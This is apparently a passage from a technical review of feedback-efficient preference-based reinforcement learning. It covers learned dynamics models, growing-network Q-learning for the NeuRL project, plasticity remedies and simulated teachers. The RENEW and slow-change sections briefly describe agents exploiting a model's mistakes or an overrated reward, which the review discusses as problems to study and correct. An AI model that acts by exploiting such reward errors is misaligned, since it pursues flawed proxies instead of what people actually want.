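
A dynamics model predicts the next state from the present state and action. It stays valid after every answer a person gives, because the answer changes the agent's estimate of the reward but not the physics of the environment. The Q-function depends on that estimate, so it goes out of date.

A learned model matters because the ideal way to choose a question involves solving a new control problem each time. Akrour's *Neuro-Incremental Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a research project summary, argues that this takes too much practice without a model. The project plans to build its model from groups of similar states. If each control problem took 200 practice runs and each question required solving two, as posterior sampling does, sixty questions would take 24,000 runs. With a good model, the agent might gather 1,000 runs once and solve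 all 120 problems by computation.

PEBBLE reuses old transitions by recalculating their rewards. A dynamics model can also predict the result of an action that the agent never took in a given state, provided the agent has tried something similar.

A learned model directly reduces the number of environment steps the agent needs, but it reduces the number of questions only if the agent uses planning with the model to ask better ones. In his 2024 talk, Akrour left open whether reusing transitions this way would make deep preference learning more feedback-efficient.

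### Planning inside the model

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, tested a method called MoP-RL, which works as follows:

1. The agent explores without a reward, and the program trains a network to predict how each action changes the state.
2. If a person has provided demonstrations, the program trains a policy to imitate them and runs it inside the model with varying amounts of random action. It assumes that the less random runs are better, and trains the reward model on these automatic answers.
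3. To choose an action, a planner draws many sequences of future actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats. The agent takes the first action of the final plan and plans again.
4. The program saves some predicted trajectories from every round of this search and asks about the pairs with the highest information gain.

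The third step searches with the cross-entropy method. If the best sequences in the first round push right with an average force of 0.6, the next round draws forces around 0.6. Plans from early rounds are worse than those from later rounds, so the saved trajectories vary without extra computation.

The planner also simulates both clips in a question at the same moment, so they start from the same state and should be easier to compare than recorded clips.

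The table compares MoP-RL with PEBBLE on two versions of a maze and on a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. A run is one trajectory in the simulator, which stands in for the real environment here.

| Task | Comparisons | Method | Runs before questions | Runs during questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% success |
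| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% success |
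| Scratching an itch | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Return of −46 |
| Scratching an itch | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Return of −27 |

MoP-RL performed better than PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons on the image maze and the scratching task. But the experiments don't show how many comparisons it would have needed to match PEBBLE. A program answered every comparison without mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal. The comparison count also leaves out the demonstrations, which are human input too.

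On the coordinate maze, MoP-RL needed 30 runs during the questions and PEBBLE needed 200, but MoP-RL used more runs in total (1,030 to PEBBLE's 350) because of its earlier exploration. Liu and colleagues argue that the same model can serve many people. If both methods reuse their exploration and every person needs the same number of further runs, MoP-RL uses fewer total runs on the maze from the sixth person onward. On the scratching task, it would do so only from the 26th, though it also gave a better result there.

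### Inventing behaviour to ask about

A planner produces behaviour that scores well under the current reward estimate, but the most useful question may be about something dangerous or simply strange. The ReQueST method, from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

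Here $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, and λ sets how much that likelihood counts. The program runs the search with four versions of *J*. The first favours trajectories on which the reward models disagree, and the second favours trajectories unlike any the person has already judged. The third favours high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model overrates. The fourth favours low predicted reward, so that the person can confirm which behaviour is unsafe without the agent having to carry it out.

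A navigation task shows how a learned model of the environment can help. The agent started near its goal and far from a trap during training, but near the trap in the test. ReQueST collected human feedback on imaginary positions all over the map, and its agent never crashed. Two other methods collected feedback only on real behaviour and never learned about the trap. Their agents crashed in 75% of tests and never reached the goal.

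But Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand and set λ to zero, so the questions could cover any position, even one the agent couldn't reach in a single step. The test therefore shows the value of invented questions, but not whether a learned model could generate them well enough. When the agent started in the same place during training and testing, questions about real behaviour worked as well as invented ones or better.

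The image-based Car Racing game is a better test because there the program learned its model, using recordings of random driving. ReQueST again did better than asking about real behaviour, mainly because the real clips rarely showed the car leaving the road. It also did better than asking about random trajectories from the same model, so choosing which trajectories to generate helped. Removing the questions about trajectories with low predicted reward hurt performance most.

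These results come from simulated users who labelled every step as good, neutral or unsafe. A 50-step driving clip takes 50 labels, so the label counts are not comparable with numbers of comparisons. Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could in principle replace the labels, but they didn't test this.

### Features that predict what happens next

REED, the method in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the reward network a second training task, predicting the next state. It does not plan or generate synthetic clips.

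The network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers. One simple layer uses this list to predict a similar encoding of the next state, and another uses it to predict the reward. Learning to predict the next state requires no human answers, so it can use every transition in the replay buffer. Actions with similar consequences should then get similar lists. If two different torques both keep a walker upright, an answer about one should also help the reward model predict the reward for the other.

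The researchers added this exercise to PEBBLE and tested the combination with a simulated teacher at several feedback budgets. The scores below are for a version of REED that must pick the true next state from a set of candidates. Each score is the return relative to that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training and ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
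|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Walking on two legs | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Walking on two legs | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Walking on four legs | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Walking on four legs | 100 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Walking on four legs | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Running (cheetah) | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Running (cheetah) | 100 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Running (cheetah) | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
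| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The table covers several budgets, so it shows how many answers REED could replace. Scores were higher with REED and 50 answers than without it and 500 on the four-legged task, and 100 answers with REED were enough to beat 500 without it on the two-legged task. REED saved about half the answers for sweeping, but for button-pressing the saving disappeared at the largest budget. The exact ratios are uncertain because the runs varied widely and the four-legged score with REED fell when the budget rose from 50 to 100.

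A second version of REED only had to make its prediction similar to the true next state. It did about as well on the walking and running tasks but failed on the robot-arm tasks. The researchers suspect that consecutive states in those tasks look so alike that the network could succeed by predicting no change. The benefit also depended on the rest of the system. With an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, the score on the two-legged task after 500 answers was 0.95 without REED and 0.93 with it.

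### Planning towards uncertainty

*UBP2*, published in June 2026, describes a method that starts with no demonstrations, recorded behaviour or pre-trained model. The agent learns the dynamics and the reward together, and it plans towards situations it doesn't yet understand. For a plan of *H* steps, the score is the average over possible outcomes of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

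In the sum, $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward at each step, $\sigma_r$ is the uncertainty about that reward, and $\sigma_d$ is the uncertainty about the next state. The final bracket covers what happens after the plan ends, using the Q-function's prediction $\mu_q$ and its uncertainty $\sigma_q$. The program estimates all three uncertainties from ensembles and adjusts the weights λ during training.

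If the weights are 1 and discounting is negligible, a familiar movement with a predicted return of 5 and a total uncertainty of 0.2 scores 5.2. An unfamiliar one with a predicted return of 4.6 and a total uncertainty of 0.9 scores 5.5, so the agent tries that one. RUNE also adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, but it has no model for looking ahead. UBP2 plans this way only while questions remain, then switches to an ordinary learned policy.

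The rule for choosing pairs is optimistic too. Each reward model predicts the chance *p* that the person prefers the first clip, and a pair's score is the average of these predictions plus their standard deviation. The program scores candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer and shows the person the highest-scoring ones to compare.

The researchers say this favours clips with high predicted rewards and high uncertainty, but the formula doesn't quite do that. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.83, while a pair with three predictions of 0.99 scores 0.99. The rule would choose the second pair, although its predictions already agree. Swapping the two clips in that pair would lower its score to 0.01. The rule may still help if it often shows people the behaviour that the reward model rates most highly, since they can then correct the model when it overrates that behaviour.

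The researchers tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection, with a program answering the questions. They compared it with RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and a version of UBP2 without its optimistic parts. The scores below are percentage success rates, averaged over a million environment steps and over the middle half of the runs.

| Task | Comparisons | UBP2 | Model without optimism | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
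|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Closing a window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Pressing a handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Pressing a coffee machine's button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Opening a tap | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
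| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammering | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| **Average** | | **76.1** | **62.6** | **60.8** | **61.6** |

On average, the model-based agent without optimism did only one or two points better than the two methods without a model, so learning a model gained little by itself. However, the results varied widely between tasks. This agent was about 20 points ahead of the better of those two methods at unlocking a door, but it almost never swept the object into the hole. Without the sweeping task, its average lead would be about four to six points. The methods also use different learning algorithms, so even this lead may not be due to the model.

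A score of 76.1 reflects early failures as well as the final success rate, so a method that learns in fewer steps scores higher even if all the methods eventually perform equally well. Every method was allowed the same number of answers on each task, so the table shows that UBP2 learned faster for a given number of answers, but not how many answers the other methods would have needed to learn as fast.

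To test the parts of UBP2 separately, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Without optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3 |

Removing the planning bonus for uncertainty about the reward made almost no difference, although it is the only bonus that directly concerns what the person wants. The bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics mattered much more, which suggests that the planner helped mainly by exploring the environment. These tests used only five runs per task, so a gap of a point or two may be noise.

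Removing the optimistic choice of pairs lowered performance by about seven points. The researchers also report that choosing pairs optimistically consistently outperformed disagreement and entropy sampling on difficult tasks. With entropy sampling, the average success rate for opening a door was 0.1%. They didn't compare the optimistic choice with choosing random pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, which worked well in QPA.

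The researchers tested smaller feedback budgets on only two tasks, and report that UBP2 stayed effective on both with far fewer answers. The standard budgets may therefore have been larger than UBP2 needed on those tasks, but two tasks are too few to estimate a general reduction. Even if UBP2 needed only half of the 10,000 answers used for hammering, a person would need at least four hours to give them.

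With UBP2, the agent's average loss per episode provably shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. But the proof is in terms of episodes in the environment, not comparisons. It also assumes that the reward model's uncertainty reliably bounds its errors, so it doesn't show how many comparisons the reward model needs to meet that condition.

### When the model is wrong

Small errors in a dynamics model build up over a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 87.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 7% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. At 97.2% per step, the chance is 57%. Searching for high-scoring plans makes the problem worse, since some plans score well only because the model is wrong.

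A person's answers about imagined clips can reinforce the learned model's mistakes. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze. One reaches the goal in seven steps, and the other takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the shorter one, which rewards the agent for exploiting the model's mistake.

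One proposal is to ask people which clip looks more realistic and use their answers to correct the dynamics model. The loss is the same as for a reward model, except that the log-probability the dynamics model gives to each clip replaces the clip's total reward.

Training the dynamics model on answers about clips takes many more questions. With randomly chosen clips, the model needed about a million answers to match training on 1,000 real transitions. At three seconds each, those answers would take a person more than 800 hours. RENEW instead selects clips that start where the model is most uncertain. With 1,600 simulated answers, it raised the accuracy of a model of a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while random clips raised it to 93.2%. Using this many answers may be worthwhile where new data is dangerous or impossible to collect, but 1,600 is about 27 times as many as MoP-RL used to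 learn the reward in its coordinate maze.

Some clips generated with a learned model are impossible to understand. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that their usual search produced such clips even when they gave realism a lot of weight. They had to start each clip from a real recorded state and keep every step close to the model's predictions. Learning from images is also hard for a planner. UBP2 did worse than a method without a model when both learned to control a simulated cheetah from images.

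Another possible safeguard is to avoid plans that the model is uncertain about. *UBP2* tested this after training by subtracting the uncertainty terms instead of adding them. The score fell from 77.7 to 30.8 for opening a drawer and from 36.4 to 6.4 for sweeping. The paper's tentative explanation is that its uncertainty estimates are useful for exploring but don't reliably indicate risk.

### The cost of planning

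For every real step, UBP2's planner tries 512 action sequences in each of six rounds. Each sequence is seven steps long, so the planner predicts about 21,500 steps for each one the agent takes. At the listed rate of 12 questions every 2,500 real steps, a budget of 500 questions lasts about 105,000 steps, and the agent plans this way at every one.

Longer plans take more computation and don't always help. Extending them from 7 to 11 steps improved three tasks but made five others worse, and the score on the sweeping task fell from 36.4 to 15.0. The plan length was chosen separately for each task, and a person teaching a new task would have to answer extra questions to do the same.

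A person may also have to wait for the computer between questions. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to ReQueST and MoP-RL, which repeatedly generate clips, collect feedback and retrain the reward model. In the paper's method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes. The program then cuts clips from those drives and presents all the questions in one session.

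The person can also say that a clip was unsafe, so an answer can convey more than a plain choice. In one version, an ordinary choice counts as a 75% preference for the chosen clip, and a choice made because the other clip was unsafe counts as 100%.

In experiments with real users, having a person drive to generate clips took much less computation than other methods and sometimes led to better driving. But the person does the searching that the planner would otherwise do, so the human time includes the minutes spent driving as well as those spent answering questions.

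## Would steadier training with growing networks help?

No experiment has yet shown that growing networks reduce the number of comparisons an agent needs. They have made training steadier on some simple control tasks, and a related method has done well on small video games, but the agents in those tests received the true reward. The argument for using them with human comparisons also has a gap, because stored Q-functions go out of date whenever the reward estimate changes.

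### The conjecture behind NeuRL

The argument comes from NeuRL, a four-year French research project that Akrour coordinates. It began in February 2024 and has a grant of about €292,000. Its test case is learning the crop-management task described in Akrour's talk without help from a reinforcement-learning expert.

Akrour argues that preference learning requires solving a control problem between questions to the human, which deep reinforcement learning can't do reliably. He concludes that asking fewer questions will take reinforcement learning that is reliable and learns from little practice. For reliability, he suggests entropy-regularised updates with growing networks, but he presents this as a question in his slides.

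As a made-up example, suppose each question compares the best policies for two plausible rewards, and each training run succeeds 70% of the time. Both runs must succeed for the answer to be useful, which happens for 49% of questions, so getting 24 useful answers takes about 49 questions. If 95% of runs succeed, it takes about 27. Better reliability alone saves less than half the questions in this example, much less than the gap between dozens and hundreds. The larger saving would have to come from making it possible to generate good questions at all.

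### Averaging past Q-functions

Ordinary training is unsteady partly because the agent collects its own data. If its Q-function overrates an action, the agent takes that action more often, so its next data comes from different situations. The Q-function is also least reliable in situations that the previous policy rarely visited. Limiting how much the policy changes at each update reduces both problems.

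The entropy-regularised update does this with a penalty. In each state *s*, it chooses the action probabilities *p* that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q_i(s,a)-\frac1\eta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

The first sum is the expected return under the latest Q-function. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far *p* is from the old policy $\pi_i$. A larger η weakens this penalty and allows bigger changes to the policy.

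At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so the slope must be the same for every action:

$$Q_i(s,a)-\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}+1\Big)=c$$

Solving for *p* gives the new policy, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_i(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_i(s,a)}$$

The old policy came from the same formula, so it contains the Q-function before that, and so on back to the start. If the first policy chose every action with equal probability, then

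$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{k=0}^{i}Q_k(s,a)\Big)$$

Suppose there are two actions, η is 0.5, and three successive Q-functions give the values below. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value under the latest Q-function.

| Update | New Q-values | Sum so far | Chance of first action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 62% | First |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 82% | First |
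| 3 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 73% | Second |

After the third update, the sums differ by 2, so the regularised agent chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, while the greedy agent switches completely to the second. The regularised agent has lost little if the third estimate was a mistake, but if it was correct, the agent needs three more estimates like it before it favours the second action.

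Averaging helps most when the errors are independent. Suppose the first action is better by 0.5, and independent estimates of that difference have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate would put the actions in the wrong order 31% of the time, but the average of 25 would do so only 0.6% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, because each Q-function usually starts from the previous one and trains on much of the same data.

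### Storing the sum in a growing network

A program that follows the formula exactly has to keep every past Q-function. It can't combine two neural networks by adding their weights, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the outputs wouldn't add. The program could store all the old networks, which takes more and more memory, or train one network of fixed size to approximate their sum. The approximation is never perfect, and training the network on new data can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

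A cascade network, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1989, avoids the problem by adding units as it learns. Each new unit receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier units, and the program then freezes the earlier units so their outputs never change.

Della Vecchia, Shilova and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Cascading Networks*, used this to store the sum of the Q-functions exactly. For example, if the network has one unit with output φ₁, the first Q-function might be 2φ₁. After a second unit with output φ₂ is added, the second Q-function might be 1.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂. Their sum is 3.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, so the program has to store only the two coefficients, 3.5 and 0.5. This works because φ₁ has not changed since the program learned the first Q-function.

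Their algorithm, MICARL, repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes 10,000 steps under its current policy.
2. The program freezes the existing hidden units and adds new ones, typically 10, 20 or 50.
3. The new units learn the difference δ between the new Q-function and the previous one.
4. The program adds δ to the previous Q-function, then adds the result to the running sum, which determines the next policy.

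Learning only the difference should need few new units, because the policy changes little between updates and so its Q-function should too. For each recorded step, the third step moves δ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\big(Q_{i-1}+\delta\big)(s',a')-Q_{i-1}(s,a)$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the estimated value of the next action is 6 and the old value of the present one is 5, the target is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The new units should therefore raise the old estimate by 1.4.

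Della Vecchia and colleagues compared MICARL with two standard deep methods, DQN and A2C, on four classic control tasks. DQN learns a Q-function and mostly acts greedily on it, while A2C trains a policy and an estimate of future reward together. Each MICARL run lasted a million steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

MICARL did best at balancing a pole on a cart. It reached the maximum score of 500 and stayed there, while the scores of DQN and A2C kept rising and falling. Its policy had almost stopped changing by the end of training.

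On two other tasks, swinging up a two-link arm and a pendulum, MICARL scored about the same as DQN and was only slightly steadier. Both did much better than A2C. MICARL's Q-functions had persistent errors on these tasks even though the network kept growing and had plenty of data, and an exact policy update can't correct those errors.

On the fourth task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, DQN did well, but MICARL and A2C learned nothing. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the top. MICARL never reached it, so all its experience looked equally bad, the Q-function was flat, and the policy stayed random.

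The comparison favours MICARL in one respect, because Della Vecchia and colleagues searched for the best number of new units and the best η on each task but used the default versions of DQN and A2C. MICARL's performance was sensitive to η. A farmer teaching an agent couldn't run such a search without a reward to measure success by, so this kind of tuning is an obstacle to NeuRL's aim of doing without an expert.

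The network also grows quickly. Each new unit connects to all earlier ones, so the number of connections rises with the square of the number of updates. With 10 new units per update, 100 updates produce about half a million connections, compared with roughly 4,500 in the default DQN network for the same pole-balancing task. With 50 new units per update, they produce over 12 million. Della Vecchia and colleagues suggest connecting new units to only some of the old ones, but left this for later work.

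### Keeping only the recent Q-functions

Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, limit the growth by keeping only the last *M* Q-functions. They keep training one Q-function instead of using a cascade network. After every 5,000 steps, the program stores a frozen copy and deletes the oldest if there are more than *M*. A graphics processor can run the copies in parallel.

StaQ also gives older Q-functions less weight. Its policy is

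$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}w_i\,Q_{k-i}(s,a)\Big),\qquad w_i=\frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^i}{1-\beta^M}$$

where $Q_k$ is the newest Q-function and τ sets how random the policy remains. Each Q-function counts β times as much as the next newer one, and the weights add up to one. With β = 0.5 and *M* = 3, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Applied to the three Q-functions in the earlier example, they give averages of 0.71 and 0.57, so the policy still slightly favours the first action.

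Davey and colleagues prove that deleting a Q-function doesn't disrupt training if *M* is large enough. With finitely many states and actions and perfectly estimated Q-functions, the policy converges to the best one for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. With imperfect Q-functions, some error remains, but the errors of different Q-functions partly cancel, as they would if the program kept every Q-function. The extra error from deletion shrinks exponentially as *M* grows.

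The theorem requires more memory than the experiments used. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's final settings for a task with two actions, β is about 0.972, and *M* must be at least 559. Davey and colleagues mostly used 300. The Q-functions deleted at that limit would have had only about 0.02% of the total weight, so it is not surprising that 300 was enough in practice.

They tested the effect of memory on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs per game, changing only the policy update. Performance rose almost steadily with *M*. Keeping one Q-function sometimes led to sudden collapses, keeping 100 worked as well as keeping all of them on most games, and keeping 300 was practically indistinguishable from keeping all. Methods that train a second network to approximate the same update did better than keeping one Q-function but worse than keeping 50. This is good evidence that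 both the averaging and the exact sum help, at least when the reward is fixed.

The table compares StaQ, with *M* = 300, with other deep methods. Higher scores are better.

| Task | StaQ | DQN | M-DQN | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 418 | 454 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −63 | −63 | −63 | −64 | −66 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 283 | −343 | −142 | 209 | 201 |
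| Driving up a hill | −199 | −105 | −99 | −131 | −191 |
| Asterix | 49 | 21 | 32 | 9 | 23 |
| Breakout | 44 | 29 | 41 | 10 | 15 |
| Freeway | 62 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 47 |
| Seaquest | 115 | 16 | 49 | 5 | 5 |
| Space Invaders | 229 | 96 | 140 | 94 | 93 |

StaQ had the best or joint-best score on every task except the hill. M-DQN, PPO and TRPO also discourage sudden policy changes, each in a different way, so StaQ's lead isn't simply due to regularisation. But these methods also differ from StaQ in other ways, such as how they explore and learn Q-functions, and Davey and colleagues include them only for reference.

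They also checked whether errors cancel. On two small tasks where a program could calculate the correct Q-function, the averaged error fell below the error of the newest Q-function as training went on. Successive errors evidently differed enough for averaging to help.

The hill task shows that steadier training can't make up for poor exploration. Davey and colleagues ran a completely random policy on it for five million steps, and the car never reached the top. When they made StaQ's agent repeat each action for about ten steps on average, the car built up enough speed and StaQ matched the best of the other methods. Comparisons might also help if the agent's attempts differ, because a person can prefer the one that got higher up the hill even when both failed.

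StaQ was designed for a fixed list of actions, but most robots in the preference-learning literature choose motor forces on a continuous scale. Davey and colleagues ran a small test on four simulated robots, in which the agent could push one motor at a time fully forwards or backwards, or do nothing. This worked fairly well on most of the robots, and giving every motor seven possible levels worked better on all but the humanoid. StaQ may suit farm decisions more easily, since a program can offer a short list of amounts of water or fertiliser.

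### When the reward estimate changes

Neither algorithm has learned from comparisons in any published test. Driss and colleagues, from the same research team, developed a preference method called PB², but they trained its agents with ordinary soft actor-critic and fixed-size networks. The effect of growing networks on the number of comparisons therefore remains unmeasured, both with real people and with simulated teachers.

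StaQ's results may not carry over to preference learning, because its stored Q-functions all estimate the same reward, whereas in preference learning each new round of answers changes the reward model. PEBBLE can recalculate the rewards in its replay buffer, but StaQ's frozen Q-functions would still reflect the old rewards. To correct them, StaQ would have to retrain each one, and a full memory can hold up to 300.

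StaQ's decaying weights would remove the influence of old rewards, but slowly. With the two-action settings above, a Q-function's weight halves about every 24 updates, or 120,000 steps. Driss and colleagues asked a new round of questions every 20,000 steps on their movement tasks, so about half the weight in StaQ's policy would rest on reward estimates at least six rounds out of date. The problem would be worse in MICARL, which never reduces the weight of an old Q-function.

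A designer could shorten the memory but would lose some of the averaging. The memory would probably work best if it started short, while the answers are still changing the reward a lot, and grew longer once they mostly confirm it.

Slow change could also be useful. If the reward model overrates some behaviour and the agent shifts towards it gradually, the person may see early signs of the shift before the agent abandons better behaviour. An average over several reward estimates might also be harder to exploit than the latest one. Nobody has tested whether these benefits outweigh the harm from outdated Q-functions.

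Training time is a separate obstacle. A StaQ run on Space Invaders took 10.5 hours, compared with 9.6 hours with one stored Q-function and 5.8 hours for DQN. Storing more Q-functions adds little time, but even DQN's run is far too long for a person to wait between questions.

### Solving a small abstract model

NeuRL's second idea addresses both the outdated values and the waiting. Akrour proposes networks that sort states into groups instead of predicting returns directly. The program would estimate how the agent moves between groups and then calculate each group's long-term value exactly.

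Suppose the groups for a field are "dry" and "moist", worth rewards of 0 and 1 per day. Under the current watering plan, a dry field stays dry half the time and a moist one stays moist 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the values satisfy

$$V_{\text{dry}}=0+0.9\,(0.5\,V_{\text{dry}}+0.5\,V_{\text{moist}})$$

$$V_{\text{moist}}=1+0.9\,(0.2\,V_{\text{dry}}+0.8\,V_{\text{moist}})$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is 6.2 for dry and 7.5 for moist. For any number of groups, the solution is

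$$V=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$$

where *r* lists the groups' rewards, *P* holds the probabilities of moving between them, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the farmer's next answer lowers the reward for moist soil to 0.5, the program can put the new number into the same equations and get 3.1 and 3.8. It needs no further practice. A computer could solve such equations for a few hundred groups in a fraction of a second, so comparing many possible questions would become practical.

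The grouping limits what the agent can learn. If the groups describe only moisture, the agent can't learn that the farmer dislikes fertiliser running into a stream, however many comparisons she makes. Hand-chosen features have the same weakness. A network could learn the groups, but a good grouping puts states together only if they lead to similar outcomes and earn similar rewards, and in preference learning nobody knows the rewards at the start. So the program would have to split groups when answers reveal a difference that matters.

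Grouping states is an old technique. According to *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), researchers have used "soft" groups, in which a state might count as 70% dry and 30% moist, and networks that learn their own groups. That earlier work mostly estimated values in one fixed problem. The paper instead trains the grouping together with a model that predicts the problem to be solved, evaluating both by the decisions they lead to. This is closer to what NeuRL needs, since the agent has to solve a new problem after every answer.

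MICARL and StaQ implement only the first of NeuRL's two ideas. The second may matter more for the number of questions, because with it, solving a control problem between questions would take little computation.

### Resets, replay and ordinary regularisation

Other researchers trace unstable training to a different cause, and their remedies don't need a growing network. A deep network may train too heavily on its earliest experience and then struggle to learn from later experience, a problem they call primacy bias. More generally, a network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind this loss that don't always occur together: some units stop responding to any input, the weights grow very large, or the network's features become so similar that it can represent fewer distinctions.

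Freezing a network's old units prevents forgetting, but restoring lost plasticity requires new units. A cascade network freezes old units and adds new ones. StaQ protects its stored copies, but the Q-function it keeps training could still lose plasticity.

The simplest alternative is to periodically reset some or all of the network's weights and retrain it on the replay buffer. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that earlier studies improved both environment-sample efficiency and final performance this way. In preference learning, a reset also removes the influence of outdated reward estimates from the Q-values, as long as the program recalculates the stored rewards before retraining. PoLiCER already resets its Q-function along with its reward model.

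Resets also have drawbacks. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) calls them a drastic intervention that causes regular drops in performance and wastes computation. Clips recorded just after a reset could show an agent doing badly at things it had already learned, and comparing them would waste the person's time. The program could avoid this by waiting until the agent recovers. Another option is to keep several networks and reset them one at a time, as *AltNet* (2025) describes.

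Milder measures may be enough. Some methods average several Q-functions trained at the same time, randomly switch off units during training, or rescale the signals inside the network to keep them in a steady range. All of these have allowed stable training with more updates per environment step. According to *AltNet*, the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so it is hard to predict which remedy an agent needs.

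Unlike growing networks, ordinary regularisation has also been tested with comparisons. In STAR's ablation, the policy penalty alone improved performance on all three tasks with the same number of simulated answers. A steadier policy update can therefore improve feedback efficiency, as Akrour's argument predicts. STAR used a fixed-size network and chose from recorded clips, without solving a new control problem for each question.

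## Do savings measured with simulated answers hold with people?

Some savings hold with people, but few researchers have checked, and the checks have been small. Most of the savings described so far come from experiments where a program answered from the true reward and never made a mistake. People make mistakes, probably most often on closely matched clips, which selection rules often pick. Savings that depend on asking about such clips are therefore the most likely to shrink when a person answers.

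### Six simulated teachers

The usual simulated teacher can tell that a clip with a total reward of 30.01 is better than one with 30. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared this perfect teacher with five others, each of which differs from it in one way:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the larger total reward |
| Random | Picks by the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1 |
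| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if both clips earn less than a threshold |
| Tie-calling | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

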